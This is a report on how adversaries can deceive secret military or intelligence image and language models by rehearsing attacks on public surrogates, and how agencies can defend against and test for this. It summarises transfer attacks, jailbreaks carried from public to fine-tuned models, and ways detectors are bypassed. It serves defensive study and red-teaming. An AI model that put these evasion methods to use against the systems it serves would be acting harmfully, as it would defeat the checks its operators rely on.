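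The choice of public models mattered, however. On CIFAR-10, leaving out the model trained on corrupted images cut accuracy under the worst attack from 89 to 57 percent. Picking a random model from each group gave 77 percent on average. Using all 24 models instead of four gained only about one point. An agency would need to find a good model from each group, but it wouldn't need many models.

The team also used four public models together to build attacks, which did slightly less damage than attacks built with the best single model. Against commercial chatbots, attacks built with several surrogate models have worked far better than attacks built with one. The team simply averaged the four models and left more sophisticated combinations to later work, so PubDef's success against the 2023 attacks doesn't show that it would stop 2026 methods.

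PubDef fails completely if the weights leak, and its accuracy fell to 0 percent in the team's white-box test. Repeated queries also defeat it. The Square attack cut its CIFAR-10 accuracy to 9 percent in 1,000 queries. When the team added slight random noise to every input, accuracy after 1,000 queries rose to 76 percent, but accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 96 to 93 percent. In their conference slides, Sitawarin and colleagues compare combining defenses to stacking slices of Swiss cheese, each covering the holes in another. Secret weights stop white-box attacks, noise and query monitoring stop query-based ones, and PubDef stops transferred ones.

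The assumption that the attacker can't train a model fits intelligence work badly, because a state has the pictures and the skill that a petty criminal may lack. Sitawarin and colleagues concede that a well-financed attacker could train a private surrogate and might get past their defence, but they did not test this. Because the method and code are public, such an attacker could also train his own PubDef model against the same public models and prepare his deception on that.

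The test also covered only small changes to pixels, so it doesn't measure the effect of nets, paint or decoys. The public models had the same categories as the target, but an agency that wants to tell one missile launcher from another will find few public models that do the same. That leaves the deceiver with worse surrogates and the agency with fewer realistic attacks to train against.

### Spare models and scrambled inputs

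Zhang and colleagues tested two other defences on their small CIFAR-10 classifier. In one, the agency divides its training data into parts, trains a separate model on each, and uses only one of them. If it learns that an opponent has stolen that model's weights, it switches to a spare, so the thief has only a surrogate for the model in use.

Splitting the data among three models made them easier to fool. Against an attacker with no inside knowledge, a single model with all the data was right 18 percent of the time, while three models with a third of the data each were right only 10 to 12 percent of the time. An attacker with stolen weights had cut the full model to 8 percent. Splitting therefore gained 2 to 4 percentage points after a theft and lost 6 to 8 points otherwise. On these figures, it would help overall only if the opponent had the weights about 70 percent of the time or more and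 the agency noticed each theft at once. Zhang and colleagues suggest making many spares only when a theft is very likely.

Training every spare on all the data would probably work better than splitting the data among the spares. A thief with one of those models would be in much the same position as the attacker in the same study who knew the data and the design but not the weights. That attacker cut accuracy to 10 percent. The agency would do about as badly after a theft as it would with split data, but until then it would keep the full model's 18 percent accuracy. All these scores are so close to guessing that they are a poor guide to how a better classifier would behave.

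In the other defence, the agency rearranges each picture's pixels in a secret way before the model processes it. Zhang and colleagues report that this makes attacks much less effective however much the attacker knows about the model, because a computed pattern depends on exact details that the shuffling destroys. But shuffling also destroys the edges and textures that such networks rely on, and it lowered the classifier's accuracy on ordinary pictures by 20 percent. PubDef reduced accuracy on ImageNet by far less.

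Shuffling the pixels would also do nothing against a good camouflage net, because it can't restore details of the launcher that the net kept the camera from capturing.

### Do fine-tuned models inherit their parents' weaknesses?

Most custom models start from a public one, and so would military versions of commercial models if the Pentagon went ahead with training on classified data. The protection an agency gets from a secret version therefore depends on how far its own training moves the weights from those of the public model.

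*With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) tested image classifiers built on a known public backbone, or main network, and varied how much the attacker knew about the rest of the process. The study made about 20,000 comparisons between surrogate and target models, according to *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that includes it.

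They also tried an attack that uses only the public backbone and does not imitate the target's further training. It generally worked better than attacks by someone with limited knowledge of the target. A deceiver who knows only which public model the agency started from may therefore do better to attack that model directly than to guess how the agency adapted it.

The method of fine-tuning matters a great deal, according to *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025). Full fine-tuning lets every weight change. A cheaper method called LoRA keeps the original weights and adds a small correction. If W is the table of weights in one layer, the new layer uses

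W + A × B

where A and B are two much smaller tables. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million weights. With A at 1,000 by 8 and B at 8 by 1,000, training adjusts only 16,000 numbers, and the layer's response to most inputs stays close to that of the public model.

The researchers found that LoRA did not protect a model against attacks prepared on its public parent. Attacks seldom transferred to fully fine-tuned models. If this holds for other models, an agency with only a few hundred labelled pictures would have difficulty protecting its model this way, because LoRA suits small datasets and full fine-tuning usually needs more data and computing.

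The researchers also concede that their attack fails after changes such as resizing or flipping the picture, so routine image preparation might have stopped it. Other attacks withstand such changes better, and some that researchers used on commercial chatbots worked just as well after the images were cropped.

Researchers have since applied the idea to video, which is closer to drone footage. *From Pretrain to Pain* (2025) describes an attacker who knows neither the target's task nor its data. Without the data he can't easily fine-tune a surrogate to resemble the target, so he alters the video to change the public model's output as much as possible. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) proposes a defence against a similar attacker, who wants the same altered pictures to fool every classifier built on one public encoder.

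Much of the work on language models concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model answer requests it should refuse. *One Leak Away* (2025) studies an attacker who writes jailbreaks on a public model for use against a fine-tuned version of it. *Accidental Vulnerability* (2025) found that fine-tuning on specialised material, such as legal or cybersecurity texts, can itself make models easier to jailbreak. The models' scores on general tests hardly changed, so an agency that checked only general ability would miss the added weakness.

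Jailbreaking a model is different from getting it to accept a forged order as genuine. Nobody appears to have measured how often a fine-tuned language model accepts the same forgeries as its base model. The rate probably depends on whether the fine-tuning covered the feature that the forger exploits. Training on genuine orders might teach a model to detect a wrong letterhead, but training on tank manuals probably would not.

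### When hardened models become surrogates

*Defense That Attacks* found that hardened models can make better surrogates, but the size of the advantage is uncertain. That study and one by Fenaux and colleagues both measured it on ImageNet, and their results only partly agree. The table gives the target's average accuracy under attack, so a lower figure means a better surrogate.

| Surrogate | Target | *Defense That Attacks* | Fenaux and colleagues |
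|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 33% | 43% |
| Hardened | Ordinary | 27% | 69% |
| Ordinary | Hardened | 48% | 70% |
| Hardened | Hardened | 13% | 68% |

In both studies, hardened surrogates worked better than ordinary ones against hardened targets. The advantage was very large in *Defense That Attacks* but only 2 points in the study by Fenaux and colleagues, although their hardened surrogates did about three times as much damage as ordinary ones on CIFAR-10. The studies contradict each other on ordinary targets, where Fenaux's team found hardened surrogates much worse.

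Differences in method could explain much of this. *Defense That Attacks* used one attack, eight surrogates and 2,000 pictures, and allowed each pixel value to change by up to 16 out of 255. Its hardened models were also made with a form of adversarial training that took less compute. Fenaux and colleagues used far more models and took their hardened ones from a public collection. Their averages are probably the better guide to how well a deceiver would do using hardened models he can already download.

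Published hardened models also help defenders. PubDef trained with them, and its accuracy under the worst CIFAR-10 attack fell from 89 to 60 percent when the team left out one of the two groups of adversarially trained models.

### The argument over secrecy

Kerckhoffs's principle, that security should rely only on a secret key, is sensible advice about a model's design, because engineers still know the design when they change jobs.

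A model's weights don't work well as a secret key, however. An enemy can't read a well-encrypted message without the key, but can fool a model without its weights by preparing on another model. An agency can also replace a stolen key in seconds, whereas replacing stolen weights means training the model again. If the agency trains on the same data, the stolen version will probably still be a good surrogate for the new one. A secret way of shuffling pixels is more like a key, though changing it would probably also mean retraining the model.

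Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding a model's mistakes. In 2024, IEEE S&P, a leading computer security conference, accepted a paper on a defence against adversarial examples. Carlini (2024) reported in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* that the code for evaluating the defence contained a bug. Changing one line cut the model's accuracy to 0 percent. The conference's reviewers had missed the bug, and an agency's own reviewers could miss a similar one in a secret defence for years.

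An agency's own model will also usually be older than a commercial one and trained on less data. In the split-data test by Zhang and colleagues, models trained on less data were easier to fool, so the secret model might be easier to fool than the public product.

The strongest argument for secrecy is that it delays the attacker. Zhang and colleagues draw a lesson from the Second World War, when each side kept finding ways to defeat the other's radio and radar equipment. Speed mattered most, both in noticing that the enemy had beaten a device and in replacing it. Suppose an attacker needs eight months to find out which model an agency uses and build a good surrogate. If the agency changes its model every six months, the surrogate is always out of date. If it changes every two years, the attacker has sixteen months to use what he learned. The new model has to differ enough from the old one,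 though, because one built from the same parent model and trained on the same data may make the same mistakes.

Hiding small facts about a model helps the defender much less. Fenaux and colleagues calculated how much an attacker gains from knowing whether the target is hardened, by comparing a game in which both sides choose at the same time with one in which the attacker sees the defender's choice first. For a single attack method, this knowledge added an average of 0.46 points of error on CIFAR-10 and 0.33 on ImageNet. When the attacker could also choose the best of nine methods, it added 0.18 points on ImageNet and nothing on CIFAR-10. They conclude that concealment can benefit the defender, but a gain this small is hard to justify given the effort of keeping a secret. The gain is small because hardening is nearly always the defender's better choice, so the attacker can guess it.

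An agency can avoid part of this dilemma by using a published defence, such as PubDef, and keeping only its own version secret. Anyone can test the method, and the agency can apply it to its own data and guard the weights. The agency's version would still get no outside testing, and a state could train a similar model to practise on. But the state would have to collect and label pictures and train a model without learning how closely it matched the agency's, which takes more work than downloading three encoders.

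## How can an agency measure its own exposure?

To estimate how often an opponent's rehearsed deceptions would get past it, an agency can rehearse some itself. Its staff can download the same public models as the opponent, and unlike the opponent, they can see how the agency's software and analysts respond. The estimate covers only the kinds of deception they try, so its usefulness depends largely on how well they imitate an opponent.

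### Playing the deceiver

The testers begin with the models a deceiver would probably use. They know where the agency's model came from, so they can include its public counterpart, other models from the same family, and the free encoders that researchers used to attack GPT, Gemini and Claude. They should prepare computed patterns on several of these at once. Attacks prepared on one encoder did far worse against commercial products than attacks prepared on three, so testing only with patterns prepared on one model could make an agency look much safer than it is.

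The testers then make the deceptions, including nets, dummies, forged letters and cropped pictures as well as computed patterns. They should make many versions and keep the ones that do best on their surrogates, as a deceiver would. They also need an unaltered version of each item for comparison. If the software also misses the launcher without the net, the net didn't cause the miss.

Testers then run the deceptions through the pipeline as analysts use it, with the same cropping, instructions and threshold. Nathaniel Bastian, who runs a DARPA programme that attacks military AI to test it, complained in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that people concentrate too much on the model. An enemy can also manipulate the surroundings, the sensors and the data links. Testers can end up with the wrong copy of the model, because software on a drone often runs a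 compressed (quantised) copy that stores the weights less precisely. Vassilev and colleagues warn in their taxonomy of attacks (NIST, 2025) that such copies keep the original's weaknesses and add new ones.

The analysts shouldn't know which items are tests, or they will examine those items more closely than usual. But a fake launcher planted in live data could end up in a real report, so someone has to log every planted item and remove it before anyone acts on it. Running the test on a separate copy of the pipeline avoids this danger, but then the analysts know it is an exercise.

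For each type of input, the testers should count how many deceptions fooled the software and how many fooled the whole pipeline. The figures below are invented. The last column gives the highest success rate consistent with the result at 95 percent confidence.

| Deception | Trials | Fooled the software | Fooled the whole pipeline | Rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nets over launchers | 60 | 12 | 12 | 30% |
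| Dummy launchers | 60 | 30 | 9 | 25% |
| Forged letters | 60 | 6 | 0 | 5% |

The overall rate, 21 successes in 180 trials, would not show the difference between the nets and the letters. The analysts rejected 21 of the 30 dummies that the software had accepted, but they caught none of the nets, because they never saw those pictures. More training for analysts might help against the dummies, but to catch the nets the agency would have to retrain the model or have people check some pictures that the software did not flag.

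Testers can also repeat the exercise with different amounts of inside knowledge. Zhang and colleagues recommended that the Pentagon assess how leaks about its models would affect attacks, and estimate what each attack would cost an adversary. If deceptions succeeded 60 percent of the time when prepared with the agency's own weights and 50 percent when prepared on public models, stealing the weights would help an adversary little. It would help much more if the success rate with public models were 5 percent.

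### What 300 failures show

Suppose the testers try 300 deceptions and all of them fail. The true success rate could still be above zero. If each deception has a chance p of working, independently of the others, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − p)^300. This equals 5 percent when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

If the true success rate were 1 percent or more, 300 trials would all fail at most one time in twenty. Statisticians call 1 percent the upper limit with 95 percent confidence. When every trial fails, dividing three by the number of trials gives a good estimate of this limit, so 100 failures give a limit of about 3 percent and 3,000 give about 0.1 percent.

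A success rate of 1 percent is still useful to a deceiver who can send many items. With 100 independent attempts, he would have a 63 percent chance of at least one success.

The trials must also be independent. If the testers photograph ten nets 30 times each, they have 300 pictures, but a net that fails in one picture will probably fail in most of its others. In the extreme case, where each net always works or never works, they have only ten trials, and ten failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 26 percent.

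Even 300 independent trials measure exposure only to the attack methods tested. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 with the older COA attack on 1,000 images. An agency that ran only that test could have estimated its exposure at below about 0.5 percent under strict scoring, but the newer PRAF-Attack succeeded 18 percent of the time.

An average can also mislead, because a deceiver doesn't pick his method at random. Suppose the testers try 30 methods ten times each, and 29 never work while one works half the time. They would see about five successes in 300, or 1.7 percent, but a deceiver using the one good method would succeed half the time. He may not know which method that is, though he can read the same papers and try the methods on public models. The agency should report the success rate of the most successful method as well as the average, and test that method again with more trials,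 since it may have done well partly by luck.

NIST's taxonomy cites theoretical limits on what testing can guarantee, but still recommends testing because it can close off many attacks and make the rest too difficult for some attackers. Where the stakes are high, the taxonomy advises organisations to consider other measures too.

### What official bodies ask for

The March 2025 edition of the NIST taxonomy, still current in November 2026, provides a common vocabulary and a catalogue of attacks, but no test procedure. It deliberately leaves open how organisations should decide whether to use a model. Its most useful advice for testers is that whoever proposes a defence should also try to break it. Researchers got past 13 defences by designing attacks specifically for them. The taxonomy also describes a lack of reliable benchmarks, so results from different papers are often not comparable.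 An agency choosing between two suppliers will therefore learn more by running its own test on both than by comparing published scores.

The NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center led work on *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), guidelines for organisations that run AI systems. The guidelines recommend testing a model thoroughly after any modification, using methods such as adversarial testing, and running a full evaluation before putting a new version into service. In May 2025, the NSA announced the centre's guidance on protecting the data behind AI systems (NSA, 2025). By November 2026, the NSA had renamed the centre the Super Intelligence Security Center. On its web page, *Super Intelligence Security Center*, the centre warns that adversaries are already "using and testing tools" against AI systems.

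DARPA has worked on the problem for longer. In 2019 it announced GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), which funded defences and public tools for testing them. Its newer programme, SABER, tests ground vehicles and aircraft that the military could deploy within one to three years. According to DARPA's *SABER*, researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks under much more controlled conditions than a battlefield, so the security risks of military AI in operation remain largely unknown.

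SABER resembles the self-test described above. A red team, which plays the enemy, attacks self-driving ground vehicles and later drones in exercises lasting at least a week. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), the team gets four levels of access, from white-box to "hidden-box", and should be ready to supply its own surrogate model. DARPA will judge the team by how much it degrades the system and the decisions of the person supervising it, and will also measure the computing power the team uses.

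For an intelligence agency, SABER's main limitation is that it excludes generative foundation models, so it will not show how easily a forged order fools a chatbot on a classified network. It also does not cover strengthening the systems, although the red team will share its findings with the defenders.

SABER has moved slowly. DARPA called for proposals for the 24-month programme in March 2025 (DARPA, 2025), but the first known contracts date from February 2026. BAE Systems won $3.9 million (SAM Daily, 2026) and Lockheed Martin $4.7 million (BidPulsar, 2026). In May the software company Kitware announced a $4 million contract to develop physical attacks (Kitware, 2026). BAE's contract runs until the end of January 2028 (HigherGov, 2026). No results appear to be public as of late 2026. Outsiders may never see detailed ones, because much of the work is secret, DARPA has to approve any publication,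 and publishing them would show deceivers which tricks work.

Britain's Foreign Office paid for RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study of how attacks on military AI could affect escalation and trust between states. It concerns strategy and governance more than testing. GCHQ's cyber centre funded Ali's study of whether detectors make the same mistakes, which is closer to a test of exposure.

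### When to test again

A test result applies to one version of one system. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023), a report on a workshop of AI and security specialists, points out that attacks and repairs may not carry over between versions of a model, or between fine-tuned copies of it. An agency should therefore retest when the supplier updates the model, and when the agency changes supplier or alters the model's training, instructions, threshold or preparation of inputs. It should also retest when researchers publish a much stronger attack, even if its own system hasn't changed.

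Model updates can move the result in either direction, as they did for PRAF-Attack, and small tests cannot reliably detect the change. The gap between Claude 4.6 and Claude 4.7 was about 7 points. With 100 pictures for each version, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in four.

Testers need new deceptions for each new version, as well as the old ones. The old set shows whether the new version still makes the earlier mistakes. But if the agency used only that set, a new version might look safe because nobody had prepared deceptions against it, or against the public models released since the set was made.

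A full test takes up analysts' time, so few agencies could run one for every update. They could run the software part automatically each time and include the analysts once or twice a year, or after a change of supplier. To know when to test, an agency should have a contract that requires the supplier to announce new versions, because a hosted product can change while its name stays the same.

### Does a second model expose rehearsed inputs?

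An agency can also run a second, unrelated model on each item and send disagreements to an analyst. A deception prepared for one model may not fool the other, and the disagreement would then reveal it.

Some evidence supports combining detectors. In Ali's test, the open detector M-B caught about half of the fake images that Hive missed, so running both would have missed roughly half as many fakes as Hive alone. The phishing detector that criminals tried to evade with cropped and blurred logos also combined several models, and pages it could not classify confidently went to analysts. Researchers found 100 adversarial pages among these, but they looked nowhere else, so nobody knows how many others the detector confidently accepted.

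The same image can also fool models from rival companies. O-Attack succeeded on 77 percent of images against GPT-5.4 and 82 percent against Claude 4.6, so at least 59 percent of the images fooled both. An analyst comparing the two models' descriptions of those images would have found that they roughly matched, because both were close to what the attacker had chosen. Comparing models should work better against attempts to make them report something precise, which succeed on far fewer images.

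Vassilev and colleagues also cite a proof that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as classifying them correctly, and report that Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods. These limits matter most when the attacker knows about the check and can practise against it. A deceiver who doesn't know which second model the agency uses can only rehearse against more models. The agency can make that rehearsal less effective by choosing a second model with an unusual encoder and keeping the choice secret.

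Checking disagreements also takes time. Suppose two models disagree on 2 percent of a million ordinary pictures and on 400 of 1,000 planted ones. Analysts would have to check 20,400 pictures to find the 400, or about 51 for each one, and would still miss the other 600. The phishing analysts had a similar workload, with 46 uncertain pages for each adversarial one.

Using a different sensor should be a stronger check than using a different model on the same picture. A net that hides a launcher from every camera may not hide it from radar, and the deceiver would need a radar surrogate to find out. Zhang and colleagues recommend combining predictions from different sensors, sampling rates and image sizes for this reason. NIST's taxonomy warns that a single model taking several kinds of input is not automatically harder to fool, because an attack on one kind can mislead it even when the others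 are intact. Keeping the models separate and comparing their answers avoids that weakness, but it doesn't help with a forged letter, for which there is usually only one kind of evidence.

The agency can use its own test to decide whether to add a second model. In the invented example, 12 nets fooled the software. If a second model spotted the launcher under eight of them, it would be worth running on every picture of a missile base. If it spotted only one, the analysts would do better to check a random sample of the pictures that neither model flagged.
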